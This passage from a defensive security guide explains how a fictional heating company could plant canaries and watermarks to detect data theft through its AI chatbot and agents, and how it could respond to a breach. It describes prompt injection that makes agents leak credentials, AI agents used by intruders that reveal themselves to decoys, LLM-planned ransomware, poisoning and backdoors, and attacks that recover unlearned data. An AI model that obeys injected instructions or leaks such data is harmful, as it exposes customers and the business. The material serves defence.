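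A larger gap, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot, is that the prototype reads only the agent's text. Agents mostly use credentials in tool calls, the structured requests they send to other software. The prototype would miss a theft like ShadowLeak, in which the agent opened a web address containing the data. Chauhan and Revankar recommend scanning each tool call in the same way before the agent sends it. Tarn can also make its decoy the login for a real but empty account that nobody uses. Any attempt to log in then alerts whoever monitors that account, however the credential got out. That alert comes later, and only if the thief tries the credential.

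### On the office network

Intruders now use AI agents to explore a network after breaking in. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), a post from a company that has sold canaries for over a decade, describes a decoy web server for catching these agents. When an agent finds the server, the server replies as though another AI system were behind it and offers to help. It then asks the agent for details such as which systems it plans to visit next and which username it is running under, and the exchange alerts the server's owner.

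The owner can also leave what Thinkst calls breadcrumbs, such as a text file on a shared drive that describes the decoy service. An agent that reads the file tends to visit the service. Thinkst reports that agents based on various open and commercial models revealed themselves every time on its test networks. The company sells the product and doesn't say how many trials it ran, so the result shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would work at Tarn. The agent's answers are less reliable than the alert. In one test, the agent supplied an invented identifying key.

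Nobody at Tarn has a reason to contact the decoy, but an employee's own agent might do so if it explores the shared drive and follows the breadcrumb. The administrator would have to rule that out before treating an alert as a break-in. The decoy also can't detect a prompt-injected assistant that stays within the mailbox and sends the data out directly.

Thinkst has also tried another kind of canary, which contains text meant to trigger a commercial model's safety refusals. It doesn't expect this to keep working, because serious attackers will use models without such safeguards.

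### In files that staff may upload

Raz and colleagues hide a mark in a file's text. Unlike a sensitivity label, the mark stays with the text when someone copies it. A filter at the AI provider or on a company's own proxy checks for the mark before the model receives the text, and can block the request and report which file the text came from.

The mark is a code that the owner's software calculates from a secret key and the file's name. For an existing document, the software writes the code into the text three times, once with different kinds of space, once with invisible characters, and once with lookalike letters from other alphabets. For a decoy document, a small language model writes the text from scratch and encodes the code in its choice of words. The software then adds two of the three marks used for existing documents. The table shows how often the filter could recover at least one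 mark from 100 test documents.

| What happened to the text | Marked real documents | Decoy documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary copying and pasting | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by a website or program | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows matter most for Tarn's careless bookkeeper. Adding more marks can make recovery worse. When Raz and colleagues added the third character-based mark to the decoys, recovery after deliberate removal fell from 97 percent to zero, because stripping out the altered spaces damaged the text that carried the word-choice code.

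False alarms are practically impossible, since random text would have to contain a valid 128-bit code. The filter found no valid code in 100 unmarked documents with either of two verification methods. In one, the provider keeps a list of valid codes. In the other, each mark contains a digital signature and the provider needs only the owner's 32-byte public key, but the signature lengthens the mark from 18 bytes to 70.

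The mark's length affects what the filter can catch. Each altered space carries two bits, so an 18-byte mark takes up 72 spaces and a 70-byte mark takes up 280. The software alters the first spaces in the document but spreads the invisible characters over the whole text. Someone who pastes only a paragraph from page three would therefore leave out most or all of the code. Raz and colleagues tested whole documents and suggest that repeating the code could help with partial copies. They also limited the method to text, so an uploaded photograph of the page would get past the filter.

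Marked text can interfere with Tarn's other tools. Exact matching and document fingerprints compare characters, so a lookalike letter can hide a customer's address from the DLP software. Converting the lookalikes back solves that problem but erases the mark, so the canary check has to come first.

Raz and colleagues also tested the filter on simulated ransomware that used a language model to plan its attack. The program searched 288 files, picked 10 with promising names, and sent their contents to the model to judge how damaging they would be. Two of the files were canaries. Without the filter, the program encrypted files and wrote its ransom note in about three minutes. With the filter, it lost access to the model after 63 seconds in one run and 113 in the other, before it had encrypted anything. Each set-up ran only once, and the program happened to choose the canary files, which had names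 designed to attract it.

The filter detects nothing if the thief runs a model on their own computer or uses a provider that doesn't check for marks. Raz and colleagues assume that a provider will cooperate but don't specify how it would notify the owner. Until providers offer such alerts, Tarn can run the filter on its own proxy and get the alerts itself, but only for devices that connect through that proxy.

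### In each customer's records

The permission tests on a copy of Tarn's system used two invented customers. Planting a separate canary record for each real customer can test isolation in the live system, where the labels on thousands of records may contain mistakes that the copy doesn't have.

Tarn adds one invented service note to each customer's records, worded identically except for a reference number that appears nowhere else. The notes must go through the same import software as the genuine ones, at the same time, so that a labeling fault affects both. Tarn's software then searches for the note's wording from every account. If an account is correctly isolated, the search returns exactly one note, the account's own. Any other reference number shows that the account can reach another customer's records and identifies that customer.

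Using the same wording in every copy of the note greatly reduces the number of tests needed. With 5,000 customers, there are about 25 million ways for one customer to see another's records, too many to test one by one. But a search that returns the five closest passages will put any visible copies of the note at the top, so 5,000 searches cover nearly all of these possibilities. The searches don't involve the language model, and a script could run them every night.

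The notes must not reach customers, or someone who asks when an engineer last came could be told about an invented visit. Tarn's software can identify the notes by their reference numbers and delete them from the retrieved passages before passing the rest to the model. The same check can also raise an alarm in daily use. If a chat with one customer retrieves another customer's note, the software can stop the answer before the model starts writing and log both accounts.

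This test can miss a mistake in a single genuine record. An employee might attach one customer's boiler report to a neighbor's account while both invented notes remain in the right place. To catch that, Tarn could add a short code to the text of every record, calculated from the customer's number in the booking database. The system would then compare the code with the account in use whenever it retrieves the record. The code has to come from a different source than the access label, or the same error would affect both. Saved memories need their own code, since a model may drop the record's code when it summarizes a chat.

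### In documents that other companies hold

Suppose Tarn licenses its service guides to a call center, which loads them into its own chatbot, and a rival's chatbot later gives answers that seem suspiciously close to the guides. Tarn can't see the rival's documents or model and can only question the chatbot and read its answers, so the canary must still be recognizable after the chatbot retrieves and rewords the text.

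Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, leave the original documents unchanged and add synthetic ones that carry a statistical watermark. The owner asks the suspect chatbot about the synthetic documents and checks its answers for the watermark. Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINELRAG*, instead describe this method as rewriting the owner's documents, but they agree that it relies on biased word choice. In the usual watermark of this kind, a secret key divides a model's vocabulary into two lists, and the model favors one list as it writes. If ordinary text used the favored list half the time, a 100-word passage would contain at least 65 favored words by chance about 0.2 percent of the time.

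Kwok and colleagues argue that this signal is fragile because the suspect chatbot dilutes the bias by answering in its own words. Their method, SentinelRAG, uses invented facts, which can survive rewording. An earlier method made false facts by linking real things, such as a real drug and a disease it doesn't treat, so users who asked about the drug could receive the false claim. SentinelRAG invents the drug as well, so users have no reason to ask about it. Tarn, for example, could describe the fault codes of a boiler that no company has ever made.

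A language model reads a sample of the owner's documents and invents 500 facts in the same style. A secret key selects 50 of them, and the model expands each into a canary passage that resembles the rest of the collection. To test a suspect system, the owner asks it about the invented items, and another model judges whether each answer matches the planted fact.

A chatbot that has never seen the documents may still match one by luck. Kwok and colleagues measured this on clean systems and found a rate of at most 1 percent, compared with up to 29 percent for the earlier method. They assumed 2 percent to be cautious. If the owner asks *n* questions and gets *m* matches, the probability of at least that many by luck is

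p = Σ (from *i* = *m* to *n*) C(*n*, *i*) × 0.02^*i* × 0.98^(*n*−*i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* questions out of *n*. Three matches out of three give 0.02³, or 8 in a million. For the earlier method Kwok and colleagues assumed a luck rate of 30 percent, at which three out of three would happen 2.7 percent of the time. SentinelRAG reached p below 10⁻⁵ on all four collections tested, which held from 2,900 to 8.8 million documents, when invented passages made up 0.1 percent of the collection. In the smallest, that is only about three passages.

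The test needs few questions, which makes it harder for the suspect to notice. Two questions gave a result significant at the 1 percent level in 80 to 86 percent of trials, depending on the chatbot's model, and six did so in at least 99 percent. Kwok and colleagues also tried rewriting the retrieved text, deleting documents that no query ever retrieved, and removing those that looked unusual. None of these eliminated the canaries without badly damaging the collection. Canaries can disrupt searches in small collections. Adding 50 invented passages to 1,000 documents changed the search results for about 10 percent of ordinary questions, so Tarn, with perhaps 2,000 passages, should add only five or so.

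The owner can give each recipient a different set of canaries by using a different secret key for each, as in a canary trap. If Tarn selected 50 facts out of 500 at random for each of two licensees, the two sets would have about five facts in common. Tarn should therefore question the rival about facts that only one licensee received or, more simply, prepare sets with no overlap. The licensees could defeat the trap by comparing their copies and deleting every passage that differs. A few canaries that are the same in every copy would survive this and show that the guides came from Tarn, but not who passed them on.

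## Deciding what an alert or a silence proves, and responding

Once Tarn Heating has detectors and canaries in place, somebody has to decide what an alert or a silence means. A detector's published accuracy isn't enough to decide either. The meaning of an alert also depends on how common attacks are, and the meaning of a silence depends on how many records a thief would take.

### How many alerts are real

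In tests by Xie and colleagues, the random strings that CanaryRAG adds to retrieved passages caught 99.2 percent of ordinary extraction attempts and raised false alarms on at most 0.15 percent of harmless questions. If one question in 10,000 were an extraction attempt, a figure invented for this example, a million questions would include 100 attempts, and the detector would catch about 99. At a false-alarm rate of 0.15 percent, it would also flag about 1,500 harmless questions, so only about 6 percent of its alerts would be real.

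If *a* is the share of questions that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the general formula is

share of alerts that are real = *a* × TPR / (*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR)

The result depends heavily on *a*, which a company rarely knows.

| Attempts among all questions (invented) | Real alerts per million questions | False alerts per million questions | Share of alerts that are real |
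|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,920 | 1,485 | 87% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 992 | 1,499 | 40% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 1,500 | 6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.7% |

Catching more attempts would hardly raise the share of alerts that are real. At 1 attempt in 10,000, only about 6 percent of alerts would be real even if the detector caught every attempt, but halving the false alarms would raise that to 12 percent. The same arithmetic applies to the data-loss-prevention rules that screen staff prompts, so Tarn should ask vendors for the false positive rate first. On the medical chatbot where Xie and colleagues measured the 99.2 percent, the false positive rate was 0.13 percent, which would make 7 percent of the alerts real.

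Tarn can tolerate such a low share of real alerts if its chatbot is not very busy. At 1,000 questions a day (also an invented figure), it would get one or two false alerts a day and a real one about every ten days. An employee could read every flagged conversation. Real attempts also tend to cluster, because copying a knowledge base takes hundreds of questions. The 99 real alerts might come from one or two accounts, while most of the 1,500 false ones would come from different customers. Sorting alerts by account would put the thief at the top of the list, unless the thief used a new account for every few questions.

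### When a canary record turns up

Nobody is likely to produce a secret canary record by accident. Suppose the record of Tarn's invented customer, Odile Farrant, has a random reference of 16 letters and digits, one of about 8 × 10²⁴ possibilities. If Tarn's software compared a billion unrelated references a day with Odile's for ten years, the chance of a match would be about 1 in 2 trillion.

Once chance is out of the question, the remaining doubt is whether somebody had a harmless reason to touch the record.

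| Who touched the canary | What the alert looks like | How Tarn can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tarn's testers | It comes from a test account | Compare it with the list of planned tests |
| Backup software | It reads every record in the store, at the usual hour | Check the schedule and where the copy went |
| A search indexer | It opens a file or link soon after somebody adds or edits it | Check which machine made the request |
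| An employee | A staff login opens one record | Save the logs, then ask the employee |

Decoy web addresses cause the most false alarms, according to *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, because people click on links and some programs fetch every address they find. An alert usually gives the time, the network address and the program that made the request. If the decoy page runs on a hosting service, the alert may show that service's address instead of the intruder's.

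Tarn could exempt its backup account from alerts, but a thief who took over that account would go unnoticed. A safer exemption would apply only when the account is used from its usual machine at its usual hour. An employee's access is harder to judge, because people open records out of curiosity as well as to steal them.

A confirmed alert shows that somebody obtained data from that store after Tarn planted the canary. It doesn't show how many real records they took, or when. An alert on a decoy key for Amazon's cloud service can arrive 2 to 30 minutes after somebody tries the key, and the thief may have copied it months earlier.

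### What silence rules out

Canaries detect large thefts much better than small ones. Suppose a company has a million records and 1,000 of them are canaries. If a thief takes *n* records at random, the chance that at least one is a canary is about 1 − 0.999^*n*. But the company learns of the theft only if its software detects a canary as it leaves or the thief later uses one, for example by phoning the invented customer. The last column assumes, for illustration, that the software misses every canary and the thief uses one stolen record in ten.

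| Records stolen at random | Chance of taking a canary | Chance of taking and using one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% |

A year without alerts should therefore reassure the company only a little. Suppose it had estimated a 10 percent chance of a 5,000-record theft during the year. Such a theft would have a 39 percent chance of causing an alert, so a year without alerts lowers the estimate to about 6 percent. For a theft of 100 records, the estimate would barely change.

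Smaller companies need a larger share of canaries. For a 95 percent chance that a random theft of 100 records includes a canary, about 3 percent of all records must be canaries. Tarn, with 5,000 customers, would need to add about 155 invented records. To have the same chance of detecting a theft of 10 records, it would need about 1,750, which is impractical.

Thieves don't usually choose records at random. A thief who wants the key-box code for 14 Mill Lane will look up that house and won't retrieve a canary record. Another might copy the customer list from the top and stop partway, so Tarn should spread its invented customers across the range of names, customer numbers and joining dates.

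Silence can also mean that the alarm is broken, for instance because alerts go to the mailbox of someone who has left. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) tells organizations to monitor their security tools for signs of failure or tampering. Tarn can test each alarm by setting it off every month.

A test that finds no leaks does not rule them out. If 3,000 independent attempts produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent, the 95 percent upper confidence limit by the rule of three. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 1,000 questions a day would leak about once a day on average if customers asked questions like the tester's.

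If the 3,000 attempts were 100 questions asked 30 times each, and a leak depends mostly on the wording, the limit is closer to 3 percent. The limit also assumes that the tester recognizes every leak. If the checking software misses one in five, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 percent.

### Rules for managing canaries

Each canary should be stored in only one location and look like the records around it. Researchers have listed the features that reveal decoys from Thinkst's free service, and *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* suggests that organizations facing skilled attackers run the software themselves.

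A canary must not contain a real person's details, or the thief could end up calling a stranger. An unassigned phone number avoids this, but Tarn would not receive the calls. Tarn could instead rent a phone number and register an email address for each invented customer, so that any call or message serves as an alert.

Tarn needs a register that lists each canary, its location, the dates when Tarn planted and retired it, and the people and programs that may access it. At least two people should be able to open the register, so that an alert doesn't have to wait while one of them is on holiday. The register must stay out of any folder that the chatbot or an office assistant searches. Tarn also shouldn't mark canaries in the customer database, because a thief could use the marks to remove them.

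Replacing the canaries every few months helps date a theft. If the leaked version of Odile's record was in the database only from January to March, the thief copied the data in those months. Retired canaries should stay in the register, since stolen data may surface years later.

With 155 invented customers, Tarn would also overstate its customer numbers by 3 percent and might send engineers to houses that don't exist. The software that prepares reports and schedules visits should check the register and leave the canaries out, without showing the list to the staff who use it. Whoever clears out inactive accounts needs the same check, or they may delete the canaries.

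### The first day after an alert

Suppose a salesman calls the number that Tarn rents for Odile Farrant, whose record exists only in the customer database, and offers her boiler insurance. Tarn should first confirm the alert. NIST recommends weighing known false positives before declaring an incident. Someone dialing at random would not know her name, but if the salesman asks for Mrs. Farrant and no employee or test explains the call, Tarn should assume a theft.

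Before changing anything, Tarn should copy the logs, including the chatbot's conversations, the passages and records it fetched, its tool calls and its outgoing connections. Some systems delete their logs after a few weeks. NIST advises preserving evidence even when prosecution is unlikely, recording every step of the investigation, and limiting who can read those records, since they may contain private data.

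The canary that appeared indicates where to look, and what to shut off.

| Canary that appeared | Likely source | What to shut off | Later repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented customer in the database | The database, or a tool that reads it | The chatbot's database login | Correct the permissions |
| Passage in the knowledge base | The document index | Access to that index | Rebuild it with correct labels |
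| Invented fine-tuning chat | The model's weights, or a copy of the training file | The fine-tuned model, and access to the file | Retrain without the private data |
| Decoy credential | The agent's context, or a file on its computer | Every real credential stored beside it | Move credentials out of the model's view |
| Invented fact in licensed guides | The licensee that received it | That licensee's access to new guides | Pursue it under the contract |

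Finding a canary from the fine-tuning chats doesn't show that the model leaked it, because somebody may have copied the training file from a shared drive. Tarn can check the file's access log and measure how strongly the model memorized the chat containing the canary. If the model barely memorized it, the file is the more likely source.

Odile's record came from the database, so Tarn should cut the chatbot's connection to it and replace the chatbot's login. The chatbot can still answer warranty questions in the meantime. NIST says some organizations let an intruder continue in a sealed-off environment to learn more about the attack. It warns that the delay can be dangerous and that organizations should consult their lawyers first. Tarn has little reason to wait, since every hour could expose more homes.

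Closing one route may not end the incident, and NIST warns that a superficial search for other affected systems can let it continue unnoticed. Tarn should search its logs for other uses of the same account, network address or wording, and delete any instructions the attacker saved in the chatbot's memory. If an employee turns out to be responsible, NIST recommends involving human resources.

Tarn can replace a stolen password in minutes, but its engineers would need weeks to change 5,000 key-box codes. Customers can remove the keys from the boxes the same day, so telling them quickly protects them better than anything Tarn can do to its own systems.

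### Whom to tell, and by when

If Tarn has customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires it to report a breach of personal data to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Tarn must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, as the law firm Wyrick Robbins explains in *5 Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Final Guidelines*.

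The 72 hours begin when a company becomes aware of a breach. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers a company aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data (*Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, 2023). Odile is fictional, so her record contains no personal data and the alert alone may not meet that standard. But if her record left the database, real customers' records probably left with it, and Tarn should not delay the investigation to put off the deadline.

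Suppose the salesman calls at 9 a.m. on Monday, and by 3 p.m. on Tuesday Tarn has ruled out innocent causes and found logs showing that the same account fetched real records. On that reading, the deadline is 3 p.m. on Friday. A cautious company would count from Monday morning. Tarn doesn't need all the details by then, since the EDPB confirms that companies may report in phases if they explain the delay.

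These rules may change. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that EU member states agreed a position on October 21, 2026 that would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports to regulators only for breaches likely to cause a high risk. The 72-hour rule still applies because negotiations with the European Parliament will begin only after Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The theft at Tarn would probably need reporting under either version, since burglars could use a list of addresses with key-box codes to get in.

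Other countries and industries have their own rules, and Tarn's contracts may require it to inform business partners too. NIST advises organizations to write down in advance whom they must tell and when, because new notification rules appear often.

### Cleaning documents, backups and weights

Tarn can clean its knowledge base by deleting the document and rebuilding the index, but if the document is poisoned, restoring a backup may bring it back. Suppose an attacker added a document with a false bank account in March and Tarn noticed in June. A May backup would contain the document, so Tarn would need to restore a backup from before March or remove the document from a later one. NIST recommends checking every backup for signs of compromise before using it.

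Removing data from a model's weights is much harder. Training on a customer's chat changes many weights slightly, and other chats change the same weights, so Tarn can't find and delete one customer's code. Unlearning methods instead train the model further until it stops giving the unwanted answer, but the information may still be in the weights.

In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether private details can be recovered from a model after unlearning. They fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people until the models repeated every answer exactly. They then applied five unlearning methods to selected details and tried to recover them from the models' probabilities.

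Several of these methods train the model to get the private detail wrong, which can push the correct characters from the top of its ranking to the bottom. An attacker who knows this can choose the least likely letter or digit at each position. After training with one method, the 7-billion-parameter model produced only nonsense when asked for the postcodes, but choosing the least likely characters recovered about 97 percent of the postcode information. The test covered only five people, but the weakness follows from the way the method works.

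Another method taught the model to answer "I don't know", but when Hu and colleagues restricted it to plausible birth years, it gave nearly all the right ones. A third method resisted these simple tricks better, but a wider search still came closer to the true postcodes than random guessing did. When they trained a model without the private details, there was nothing to recover. They also found that settings that resisted recovery often made the model worse at other tasks.

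Tarn's customers can't read the model's probabilities, but anybody with a copy of the weights can. An attacker may also succeed through conversation alone. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) made a model with 3 billion parameters unlearn facts about two invented authors. A second model then wrote and revised questions to draw out the facts, for example through role-play or multiple choice. Against four unlearning methods that had done well on standard measures of forgetting, these attacks succeeded 73 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent before any unlearning.

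These rates are rough because the software that judged whether each answer leaked a fact counted partial leaks and agreed with human checkers in only seven of ten audited cases. Asking the same questions in other languages, without any tricks, revealed the facts only about 3 percent of the time.

Further fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on some of the forgotten examples brought back more than 88 percent of the supposedly removed knowledge from pretraining. The same method failed to recover random pairs of names and birthdays that a model had learned in fine-tuning, and these pairs are more like Tarn's codes. Hu and colleagues did recover fine-tuned details, so a failed recovery attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong method.

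Unlearning works no better against poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing methods offer limited benefit over retraining. Even retraining can fail if some of the poison stays in the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1 percent of the training data and found that removing 80 percent of the manipulated examples before retraining did not undo the harm. One unlearning method did remove a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 percent of the poisoned examples, so better tools may be possible. For now, if Tarn finds several invented chats from a contractor, it should remove everything that contractor supplied.

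Retraining is affordable for Tarn because it fine-tuned on only a few thousand chats. It can start again from the developer's original weights, which were not trained on those chats, and fine-tune after deleting every key-box code from the training data. It should then delete the old model wherever it is stored, including at the hosting company, because any remaining copy would still contain the codes. If the private data was in the developer's pretraining text, Tarn can't retrain the model itself, but it can report the problem, restrict what the chatbot answers, or switch to another model.
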